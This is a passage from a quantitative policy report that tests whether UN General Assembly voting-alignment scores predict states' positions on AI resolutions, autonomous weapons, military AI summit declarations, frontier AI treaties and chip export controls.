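The rule gets 17 of 19 right, or 89 per cent. Always predicting no, the commoner outcome in this group, gets 11, or 58 per cent. (The comparison combines published scores with press reports and does not come from a published study. Where the table says only "above 0" or "below 0", the sign is an inference from the state's usual voting company.)

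This result is less impressive than it looks because most of the correct predictions were easy. For example, we can predict without ideal points that Russia and its four co-sponsors would support their own draft. The sample is also unrepresentative because governments that take the floor tend to have firm views. About a quarter of the votes cast were abstentions, but only one of the 19 states in the sample abstained.

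The vote totals limit how accurate the rule could be on the whole vote, even without a list of names. In 2023, 49 countries besides the United States scored above zero, so the rule names 50 states as opponents and can be right about at most 50 of the 57 noes. Adding all 79 yes votes gives a maximum of 129 correct out of 183, or 70 per cent. The true figure is lower if any of the 50 abstained, voted yes or missed the vote. The rule could still do much better than always predicting yes, which would be right 43 per cent of the time. It can't exceed 70 per cent mostly because one threshold can't predict an abstention.

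A simpler rule, which predicts a no from every member of the EU or the OECD and a yes from everyone else, does nearly as well on the 19. It gets 16 right. Like the score, it misses Paraguay and Zambia, but it also misses Mexico, which is an OECD member. On this evidence, seventy-odd years of voting data improve the forecast only for Mexico. A full comparison would have to include Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, South Korea and Türkiye, OECD members that often vote differently from the rest of the group, and the score could have a clearer advantage there. That comparison needs the complete list of votes, which the UN published for the Second Committee's 2025 texts, with corrections from delegations that had missed a vote.

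### Paraguay, Zambia and the states in between

Paraguay is the most instructive forecasting error. Its 2021 alignment score put it among the quarter of countries nearest to China, and by 2023 it had moved out of that quarter. Its score probably remained below zero, since two other South American states, Argentina and Chile, both scored −0.46. But Paraguay has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, it sponsored the American AI text in 2024 and not the Chinese one, and Voeten found it moving towards the United States in the 2025 votes. It then voted with the United States on AI twice in nine months, and in February it was the only state to do so.

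One explanation is that the score was out of date, in which case newer data can fix the problem. A position estimated from 2025 and 2026 votes might have put Paraguay on the right side. The other explanation is that Paraguay's attitude to AI texts depends on something the scale barely measures, such as its dispute with Beijing over Taiwan or a direct request from Washington. The February vote slightly favours the second explanation, because Israel and Argentina were closer to the United States on the scale and still didn't vote no. However, one small country is too little evidence to settle the question.

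Only 50 states scored above zero but 57 voted no, so Paraguay is one of at least seven states that voted no with a score of zero or less, or with no score. A lower threshold would catch some of them, but a forecaster would have had to know in October that the dividing line would fall below zero.

The line can move a lot between votes. In the February vote on the scientific panel, the same rule would have predicted a no from those 50 states, including nearly every EU member, but of the 50 only the United States voted no. Alignment scores don't show where the line will fall, so the forecaster needs other evidence: who wrote the draft, whether the EU has agreed a common position, and whether anyone has asked for a vote.

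Zambia's vote is a different kind of miss. Zambia was an original sponsor of both the American and the Chinese texts in 2024, and it leads a group of friendly states together with China, so one would expect it to vote yes on a text about development. It abstained because nobody had guaranteed the money for poorer countries to attend the next Global Dialogue, a practical objection that a sponsor could meet by paying for travel. A forecaster who saw only the abstention would place Zambia halfway between two camps, although it might support either side's text if the funding were guaranteed.

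### Autonomous weapons

The longest series of AI votes concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, first voted on them in 2023, adopting a draft resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting no, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as abstaining.

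A state's position on the scale forecasts this vote badly. Most of the 13 dissenters sit at the far end from the United States, but well over a hundred other states on that side of the midpoint voted yes. Neither Israel, one of the closest partners of the United States, nor Türkiye, a NATO member, supported the text, although the United States did not oppose it. India voted no, as Russia did, while most developing countries voted yes.

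Whether a government makes drones or expects to use them may be a better guide to its vote. That would cover Israel, Türkiye, Iran, Russia, China and India. It doesn't obviously cover Mali and Niger, whose military governments had grown close to Moscow, and it wrongly predicts that France or the United States would also have withheld support. But it does predict the Israeli and Turkish abstentions, which ideal points don't. The committee also took 11 separate votes on parts of the text. These probably show the disagreements better than the final tally, but the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's file leaves out votes on single paragraphs.

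The plenary adopted the text just before Christmas by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Ten fewer states recorded a vote than in committee, so lower attendance explains part of the drop in support. A year later, support rose between committee and plenary. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in committee and 166 to 3 with 15 in the plenary, on a text that set up informal talks in New York. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called it a record number of votes in favour. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a text that called for completing the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

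Small changes like these are hard to interpret. Five fewer states voted yes in committee in 2025 than in 2024, but eight fewer took part, so the share voting yes rose from 91 to 92 per cent.

### Military AI and nuclear command

Votes on wider military uses of AI show a sharper change, which came when the United States turned against the Dutch and South Korean text in 2025. Klare reports that Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. This put the United States, which is at one end of the scale, with two of its adversaries and against most UN members, including nearly all of its allies. Like the 2026 vote on the UN human rights chief, this split doesn't fit a one-dimensional scale.

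The same thing happened, more strikingly, with the Assembly's first text on the risks of building AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. The First Committee approved it in the autumn of 2025 by 118 votes to 9. According to the United Nations press release, the nine were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to have them. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against the text.

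France's vote shows how far the usual coalitions broke down. The country voted with Russia and North Korea and against almost the whole Group of 77, and no other EU member joined it. France's alignment score is moderately pro-American, so a forecaster relying on that score would not have expected this vote. Predicting a no from every nuclear-armed state would have identified six of the nine no votes, with false alarms only for India, Pakistan and China.

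The abstentions on this text probably follow the old divide more closely than the no votes do. If turnout was close to the 177 votes cast on another text in the same committee that autumn, about 50 states abstained. Many of them are probably US allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the votes and later corrections, so a researcher could check this state by state.

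These texts also come from a committee that now votes on most of its proposals, and the AI texts were unusual only in which states voted together. In 2025 the committee adopted 63 proposals, 49 of them by recorded vote, and delegations requested 160 votes on whole texts or parts of them.

### Which votes follow the usual divide

| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Accuracy of always predicting yes | Does it follow the US–China divide? |
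| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 93% | Barely: most dissenters are far from the US, but so are most supporters |
| Autonomous weapons, plenary, 2023 | 152–4–11 | 91% | Barely |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 91% | No: both sides mostly voted yes |
| Autonomous weapons, plenary, 2024 | 166–3–15 | 90% | No: both sides mostly voted yes |
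| Military AI, plenary, 2024 | 159–2–5 | 96% | No: both sides mostly voted yes |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 92% | No: both sides mostly voted yes |
| Nuclear command, committee, 2025 | 118–9–about 50 | About 67% | No: nuclear powers from both ends voted no |
| Scientific panel, plenary, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | 97% | No: the US had one supporter |
| Russian draft, committee, November 2026 | 79–57–47 | 43% | Yes, with exceptions such as Paraguay |

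Only the Russian draft clearly follows the divide that the alignment score measures, and it is also the only text in the table written by one of the United States' main rivals. One case is weak evidence for a rule, but it suggests that authorship deserves more attention than subject. The Chinese-led resolution of 2024 does not fit this pattern well, since the Assembly adopted it without a vote and the United States was among its sponsors. However, relations between the United States and China, and the American attitude to UN texts, have changed considerably since then.

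Large majorities in the General Assembly have had little effect on the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks run by consensus, so one government can block a text that 160 support. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that a review conference in November 2026 ended without treaty negotiations after 13 years of discussion, and that the United States and Russia resisted most strongly. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that Russia had insisted on removing a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

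Rauf also thinks the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to write them elsewhere, as the Oslo Process did when it produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. The voting record would then be an obvious source for guessing who might join such a treaty, but a very imprecise one, because many of the more than 150 supporters have never had to decide whether to give up a weapon.

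## Test on who signs international AI declarations and treaties

If governments move the autonomous weapons talks out of Geneva, forecasters will have one published study to build on. *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (Rosendorf, 2021) examined which states supported a preemptive ban on these weapons, at a time when about 30 did. It is the closest thing to a published test of who would join an AI treaty, but its main findings are not about UN voting.

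### Support for a ban on autonomous weapons

Rosendorf's theory is that states favour banning a weapon early when they lack the means or the motive to develop it. The study analyses national positions at a single point in time. Support for a ban was less likely among states with greater financial and technological capacity, and more likely among states with a strong humanitarian orientation and those deeply involved in certain arms control agreements. Mixed regimes, which combine features of democracy and autocracy, were more likely to support a ban than either democracies or autocracies.

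The finding on regimes complicates forecasting from ideal points. Ideal points correlate with liberalism, so if support peaks in the middle of the scale, a model in which support rises or falls steadily along it could show no relationship.

Estimates for each predictor are probably imprecise because there are only about 30 supporters, and a common rule of thumb is to have ten positive cases per predictor. Silent states are also a problem for any study of this kind. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that 97 countries had publicly explained their views since 2013 and that 30 explicitly sought a ban. Always predicting "no support" is therefore right for 69 per cent of the countries that had spoken, and for 84 per cent of all UN members if silence counts as a no.

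Later lists allow a rough check. Stop Killer Robots (2019) named eight firm opponents of a new treaty: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the campaign's researchers counted 12 opponents of a ban, 127 supporters and 53 states without a clear position. France and Turkey had left the list of opponents, and Belarus, Estonia, India, Japan, North Korea and Poland had joined it. Differing definitions may explain part of the growth from 30 supporters to 127, because Human Rights Watch separated states that wanted any new treaty from those that wanted a ban.

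Rosendorf's theory fits most of the 12 countries. Six are nuclear-armed, and South Korea and Japan are rich and technically advanced. Estonia and Poland have a strong motive to arm because they border Russia.

Alignment scores fit the list much less well. On the 2023 scores that Airaudo and colleagues published, where the United States is 1 and China is −1, the opponents include Israel at 0.86 and South Korea at 0.11, but also India at −0.69 and North Korea at −0.99. Eight of the 12 score above zero. A rule that predicted opposition from all 50 states above zero would be right about those eight and wrong about the other 42. (This comparison, like the others in this section that match signatory lists with scores, uses public lists and does not come from a published study.)

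Rosendorf's conclusion also names the states that matter most: Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In a passage quoted on Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, Rosendorf expects their participation to be "exceedingly difficult" to secure if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. All four were still opposed in 2026. The forecast was correct but easy, because all four had already declared their opposition by 2019.

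An earlier thesis, Rosendorf's *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), tried to forecast the outcome of the talks. It estimated state preferences by content analysis of government statements, then applied the median voter theorem, under which the middle voter's position wins when preferences lie on one line and a majority decides. If five states want rules with a strictness of 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, a text at 6 would beat any alternative in a head-to-head majority vote.

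The Geneva talks run by consensus, so the middle state doesn't decide. If each of the five states refuses anything stricter than it wants, they can't agree on a text stricter than 1. A treaty that any state may join would attract four signatories with a text at 2, three with a text at 6, and only one with a text at 9. To forecast membership, a forecaster therefore needs to know both each government's position and how demanding the text will be, which its drafters may settle with particular members in mind.

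### The military AI summits

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits offer a sequence of three texts on one subject. The Netherlands and South Korea started them, and each summit ended with a voluntary document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, gives the endorsements:

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
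| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 of 85 attending | No | No |

Other counts differ a little. Press reports in 2023 gave more than 60 endorsements for the first text. About 60 of the 96 countries represented in Seoul endorsed the second in 2024, and 35 countries had endorsed the third when the 2026 meeting closed.

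Always predicting "will sign" would have been right for about 62 per cent of participants in Seoul, but only about 41 per cent in A Coruña on the closing count and 47 per cent on the later one. Always predicting "will not sign" in A Coruña would have been right for 59 per cent, or 53 per cent on the later count. Giving every state the Seoul base rate of 0.625 would have produced a Brier score of 0.27 on the later count, slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every state a probability of 0.5.

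RSIS attributes part of the fall to momentum lost while the third summit was delayed, and to worse relations between the United States and both China and Europe, including over Greenland. It does not think a rival process at the UN drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

A more demanding text is an unlikely explanation, because Pathways to Action adopted only two of the five core recommendations of the summits' expert commission. It left out a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on the UN's 2025 text about AI and nuclear weapons. In this case UN votes were a good guide to what the drafters would leave out, which is a more modest use than predicting who would sign.

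The American reversal is harder to forecast from older votes. In Seoul the United States signed and China did not, so a model fitted to that list would probably give countries with higher alignment scores a higher chance of signing. It would therefore rank the United States as the most likely signatory at A Coruña. Updating the scores would not fix this, because the American score is always 1, whatever the government does.

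A wrong forecast for the United States would barely change standard accuracy measures. If the model gave it a 0.9 chance of signing and it did not sign, the squared error would be 0.81, which adds less than 0.01 to the Brier score when averaged over 85 states. The model could therefore score well despite being wrong about the participant with the most advanced military AI. It would be sensible to report forecasts for the United States and China separately.

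A much simpler method, which assumes that a government will treat a text as it treated the last one from the same countries, would have predicted the change. Three months before A Coruña, the United States voted against the successor to the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, so this method would have predicted an American refusal. That vote was more useful here than seventy years of votes on other subjects.

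That method would still have missed most of the other refusals. Only five states voted against the UN text in committee, so at least 40 of the 45 participants that did not endorse Pathways to Action had not opposed the UN text there. Some may have abstained or missed the vote. For others, endorsing a document about their own armed forces probably needed more approval at home than a yes vote at the UN.

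### Lists that follow the UN divide

The Council of Europe's AI convention follows the divide most closely. The 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up this treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law with the EU and 11 other states. On 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it, as did the EU on behalf of its 27 members. All nine individual signatories had 2023 scores above zero, from San Marino at 0.05 to the United States at 1.00, and so did every EU member.

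On the first day, 36 states had signed or were covered by the EU's signature. A rule that predicts a signature from every state with a UN voting score above zero names 50 states, including all 36. It is right for 93 per cent of UN members, against 81 per cent for always predicting "will not sign". The scores use votes cast before 2024, so the test is out of sample. This is the best result for UN voting data in the AI record, but a rule that names only Council of Europe members is equally accurate. That rule wrongly names 12 members that had not signed and misses Israel and the United States.

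Some evidence comes from the states that helped negotiate the treaty without belonging to the organisation. Ten of them are UN members. Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States score above zero, while Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay score between −0.45 and −0.55. By mid-February 2025, four of the first five had signed, including Canada and Japan that month, and none of the second five had. The sample is tiny, but the score separates states that took part in the same talks.

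Support for the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, follows the divide with more exceptions. The declaration is voluntary and covers areas such as testing, legal compliance and human responsibility. Natorski describes it as a slowly expanding framework open only to states, and reports that its endorsers set up three working groups after first meeting in March 2024. By the end of 2024, more than 50 governments had endorsed it, most of them European or allied to the United States, but China, Russia, India and Brazil had not.

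The exceptions, Singapore (−0.67), Morocco (−0.70), Malawi (−0.49) and Libya (−0.88), are all well on the Chinese side of the midpoint. Singapore and Morocco both have long-standing military ties with the United States, which their UN votes don't reflect. A forecaster would do better to add a variable for defence cooperation than to refine the voting scale.

The signatories of a Chinese-backed agreement fall mostly on the other side of the divide. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African states and 12 Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No African state and only a few Asian states scored above zero in 2023, so at least 20 of the 29 must be on China's side.

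A score below zero is a weak predictor of signing, because about three quarters of all UN members, some 140 states, score below zero, and only 29 signed.

### Lists that cut across it

The general AI summits have produced broader lists. This table counts signatories by their 2023 scores for the summit texts with a clear list of states, and for two newer texts on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models:

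| Text | States | Score above 0 | Score below 0 | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 14 | 14 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | 14 | 13 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 | 13 | 7 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, November 2026 | 9 | 7 | 2 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

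If alignment had no bearing on who signed, about 26 per cent of signatories would score above zero, since 50 of the 193 UN members do. In every list in the table, at least 50 per cent do. Countries on the American side are therefore over-represented even in the evenly split Bletchley list, although it also includes China, Indonesia (−0.93) and Saudi Arabia (−0.92).

Switzerland, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, has a score of −0.03. The previous section's test on the Russian draft assumed that this score was above zero, so that test should count one more miss. The threshold then classifies 16 of the 19 states correctly, the same number as the rule based on EU or OECD membership, so the voting data add nothing in that test.

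The Bletchley Declaration can't test a forecast of who signs, because every government that attended the summit signed it. Its list of signatories shows whom the British government invited and who accepted. Six months later in Seoul, China attended the ministerial session but didn't sign the statement, while Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, did. Most of the other signatories were the same.

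The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 did not follow the earlier pattern. About 60 signatories, including China and India, backed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. These two countries had the first and third highest scores on the 2023 scale, so a forecast based on the scores would have correctly predicted that they would act together. But their reasons differed. Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the text didn't deal adequately with the harder questions about national security.

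That difference mattered in November 2026, when the UK signed the second Paris text, which deals directly with safety and security, and the United States again did not. The British score was 0.73 throughout. An ideal point model would not capture the difference between the two refusals, or between the European and American votes against the Russian draft.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026. That month, the United States also refused to sign the military AI text in A Coruña and voted against the UN's scientific panel. No single position on a scale could have predicted all three decisions, because the texts had different subjects and made different demands, and the American government judged them separately.

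The September 2026 call is the most useful of these lists for a forecaster because signing it didn't depend on attending a summit. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 states, plus the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and talks on an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which appeared a day after the launch, puts the number of countries at 21.

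Thirteen of the first 20 are on the American side of the midpoint, such as Germany (0.33), Canada (0.39) and Australia (0.30). The other seven are Türkiye (−0.16), Singapore (−0.67), Kenya (−0.74), Kazakhstan (−0.76), South Africa (−0.81), the United Arab Emirates (−0.84) and Bahrain (−0.90). Here is how three simple rules do on this list and on the Council of Europe convention:

| Rule | Convention, first day | September 2026 call |
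| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody signs | 81% | 90% |
| States scoring above zero sign | 93% | 77% |
| Members of one club sign (Council of Europe; EU or OECD) | 93% | 81% |

On the call, both of the more elaborate rules are less accurate than predicting that nobody signs, because most of the states they name did not sign. The rules are still somewhat informative, since 26 per cent of the 50 states with scores above zero signed, against 5 per cent of the rest. Forecasting with those two rates gives a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.093 for giving every state the overall rate of 10 per cent. This small gain overstates how well the states' scores predict signing, because the two rates were calculated from the list itself.

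The voting record also can't explain why Bahrain or Kenya signed and Sweden (0.26) or Poland (0.29) did not. Norway's and Finland's leaders are listed first, so personal contacts may explain some of the signatures. Many absences may be delays, since the call stayed open to other leaders after it was published. At least three of the seven on China's side of the midpoint have close ties to Washington in other areas. The UAE and Singapore, for example, also signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

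### What these lists can teach about a binding treaty

No binding international agreement on the safety of frontier AI existed in early December 2026, so a forecast cannot be tested against one directly. The Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it, but it excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese-backed agreement is also a treaty, but it sets up an organisation. The latest texts on frontier AI leave binding rules for later. The September call is for UN members to "explore" creating an institution, and the November declaration commits its signatories to common evaluation methods and better reporting.

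Of the lists, that declaration is the closest in subject to a safety treaty. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces it in full. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to keep mechanisms for shutting them down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and acknowledged the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

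Signing requires little of a state, so the list is limited evidence of who would join a treaty with inspections. Only five of the 20 states behind the September call also signed in Paris seven weeks later: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15 may simply not have attended.

Selective attendance can also distort the base rate. At A Coruña, 85 of 193 UN members (44 per cent) attended and 40 of those (47 per cent) endorsed the text, or 21 per cent of all members. Always predicting "will not sign" is therefore right for 53 per cent of attendees and 79 per cent of all members. A treaty forecast should estimate attendance and signing separately, because the host's invitations and a ministry's travel budget affect attendance, while the content of the text matters more for the decision to sign.

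The countries that a treaty on frontier AI would need are easier to identify than the countries that would join it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a full agreement in which the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its executive council. The draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty.

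The one-dimensional model can produce a near-universal agreement or a one-sided one, but not a treaty that begins with the United States, China and a few others. On a line, a text that attracts both rivals should also attract nearly every country between them, as the New Delhi declaration roughly did. If Washington and Beijing reached such a bargain, they would do so because they lead in AI and each fears what the other might build, and UN votes don't measure either of these factors.

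*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that how dangerous a government believes AI to be is a better predictor. It argues that states accepted international inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. It assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would be similarly convinced of the danger, since leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a public warning about the risk. But those signatories are mostly scientists and executives, and their governments may disagree. The paper also assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a government that is ahead has more to lose from a freeze.

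No published forecast appears to estimate how likely specific states are to join a binding agreement on frontier AI. Treaty proposals describe what a treaty should contain and whose participation it needs, and the one statistical study of support for AI treaties covers weapons.

The September call remains open for endorsement, so it could provide a small test in the meantime. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris text, which cites the call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, but they were not among the first 20 states to endorse the call. If alignment matters most, the United Kingdom (0.73) and France (0.47) should endorse it well before Sierra Leone (−0.64). If a government's last signature on a similar text is a better predictor, all four are about equally likely to endorse it.

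## Test on export controls and rival technology blocs

Export controls and technology blocs are a harder test of UN data than declarations, because a government that takes part can lose customers, investment and good relations with China. Economists have done part of the groundwork by testing whether countries that vote differently at the UN also trade and invest less with each other.

### Trade and investment

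A gravity model predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the barriers between them, such as geographic distance or tariffs. Economists add ideal point distance as another barrier and check whether pairs that vote further apart trade less than the rest of the model predicts.

*Changing Global Linkages* (2024), by Gita Gopinath and three colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, uses this method to sort countries into a US-leaning bloc, a China-leaning bloc and a nonaligned remainder. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, trade between the two blocs fell by roughly 12 per cent relative to trade within them. Foreign direct investment, the money firms put into factories and other businesses abroad, fell by roughly 20 per cent. The trade figure nearly matches the 11.8 per cent that the Federal Reserve economists found with 2021 positions, but this is limited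 confirmation because both teams sorted countries by UN votes and studied the same war.

The European Central Bank's *Beyond borders* (2024) measures the geopolitical distance between each pair of countries instead of dividing them into blocs. It covers trade in manufactured goods from 2012 to 2022 and finds that a 10 per cent increase in distance lowers trade by about 2 per cent. The distance between the United States and China grew by roughly 10 per cent after 2018.

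Effects from different studies are hard to compare because the data and methods differ, so *Horizontal and Vertical Connector Countries in a Geoeconomically Fragmenting World* (Aiyar, Ohnsorge and Yilmazkuday, 2026) applies one method to several kinds of transaction. Distance between countries' UN votes reduces foreign direct investment most, followed by exports and then cross-border holdings of stocks and bonds. If the same order holds for AI, UN votes should predict where firms build chip plants and data centres better than they predict who buys chips from whom.

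None of this forecasts export controls. A gravity model estimates an average over thousands of country pairs and all their goods, while an export control stops only particular products. ASML's sales to China rose sharply in 2023, the year the Dutch controls on its machines began, mostly because Chinese firms bought models that the controls didn't cover. Anyone who looked only at total trade would have concluded that the Netherlands and China were getting closer.

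### Connector countries

Some governments trade with both sides on purpose. Gopinath and colleagues called them connectors, and Aiyar and colleagues turned the idea into two measures. Write D for the distance in UN votes between country i and its partner j, and w for that partner's share of country i's exports:

Vulnerabilityᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ

Connectednessᵢ = √( Σ wᵢⱼ (Dᵢⱼ − Vulnerabilityᵢ)² )

Vulnerability is the average distance from the country's customers. Connectedness is the standard deviation of those distances, so it is high when a country sells to governments all along the scale. Here are three invented countries, each with one customer at a distance of 0.5 and another at 2.5:

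| Country | Exports to near customer | Exports to far customer | Vulnerability | Connectedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 10% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.6 |

If C shifts exports from its far customer to its near one until its exports are divided like B's, it becomes less vulnerable and more connected. If it continues until they are divided like A's, it becomes even less vulnerable but loses all its connectedness.

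Vietnam comes close to B, with export markets balanced across the political spectrum. Mexico takes investment from the European Union and China but sells almost entirely to the United States, so it is more a link in a supply chain than a country with diversified customers. Mexico's alignment score was −0.45 in 2023, on the Chinese side of the midpoint, whereas a forecaster looking only at exports would put it close to Washington.

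Aiyar and colleagues also find that emerging and developing economies are more vulnerable than advanced ones, particularly in their foreign borrowing and investment, and more connected in almost every kind of transaction. Governments of such economies lose more by choosing a side, so they have reason to join two rival groups if both allow it. However, export connectedness has fallen since 2016, and it has fallen most in the most vulnerable countries.

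### Whom other states back

In *Bloc Politics at the UN*, Nurullayev and Papa (2023) studied which side other states take when China and Russia agree with each other and disagree with the United States. They used 219,625 observations from General Assembly votes between 1991 and 2020. China and Russia had much broader support than the United States. Members of the Group of 77, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security group that includes China, Russia and India) were more likely than other states to vote with China and Russia, and NATO members were more likely to vote with the United States.

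Over the thirty years, the groups outside the West increasingly sided with China and Russia, while NATO's tendency to side with the United States showed no clear trend. Nurullayev and Papa conclude that informal groups now behave more like blocs than formal alliances do. This is a problem for forecasting a US-led coalition from a list of treaty allies.

The 219,625 observations overstate the size of the sample. If each is one state's vote, they cover roughly 1,200 resolutions, many of which recur every year with the same supporters. States also join groups whose members already agree with them, so the association between membership and voting doesn't show that membership changes votes. The pattern also applies imperfectly to technology. Eleven members of the Group of 77 have since signed the main US-led declaration on AI supply chains, including India, which also belongs to BRICS and the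 Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

### Who adopted chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American firms dominate some kinds of chipmaking equipment, but Japanese firms and ASML of the Netherlands make machines that China could have bought instead. The United States pressed both governments for months, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began controlling 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences to export some of ASML's lithography machines; it had withheld a licence for the most advanced ones since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules. China responded that summer by requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

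On 2021 votes, the latest full-year scores a forecaster could have used when the American campaign began, Japan scored −0.32 and the Netherlands −0.01. Forty countries besides the United States scored higher than Japan, including Micronesia (0.35) and North Macedonia (−0.07). Washington did not press Micronesia to control lithography machines, because it decides which countries to ask based on their place in the supply chain, which voting records don't show.

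Alignment could still help to predict who agrees. Spain, France, the United Kingdom and Canada followed in 2023 and 2024 with national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, which apply to many destinations. Here are the six governments' scores:

| Country | Score in 2021 | Score in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| France | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 0.11 | 0.39 |
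| Netherlands | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Spain | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Japan | −0.32 | 0.03 |

This comparison and the others in this section that match public lists with the scores of Airaudo and colleagues do not come from a published study. A rule that predicts adoption for countries scoring above zero identifies three of the six adopters with 2021 scores and all six with 2023 scores. The 2023 scores make the rule look more accurate than it is, because they include votes cast after Japan and the Netherlands had decided. Ranking countries works better here than a fixed threshold, since all six were among the 41 highest-scoring countries in 2021, out of more than 190.

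Among the governments that Washington approached, the scores don't distinguish those that were willing from those that were reluctant. In 2024 American officials also pressed South Korea, which makes memory chips and some equipment. South Korea scored higher than Japan in both years. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other governments with comparable rules. It did not exempt South Korea or Israel, although Israel had the second-highest score in the world.

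A government whose votes are far from Washington's can also agree to export controls, as Malaysia did. Malaysia scored −0.84 in 2023. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. At the time, Washington suspected that smugglers were moving chips to China through Malaysia and was considering limits on sales there. Malaysia had much to lose from such limits because it wanted chips for its fast-growing data centres. Its rule is narrower than the Japanese and Dutch ones, since it covers American products and Malaysian manufacturers lose no sales.

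### The tiers of the diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule. It gave 18 partners nearly unrestricted access to AI chips, barred sales to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and capped what every other country could buy without a special arrangement. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

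The rule never took full effect, but it is still a useful record of whom Washington trusted with chips. Seventeen of the 18 partners are UN members (the other is Taiwan), and all 17 had 2023 scores above zero:

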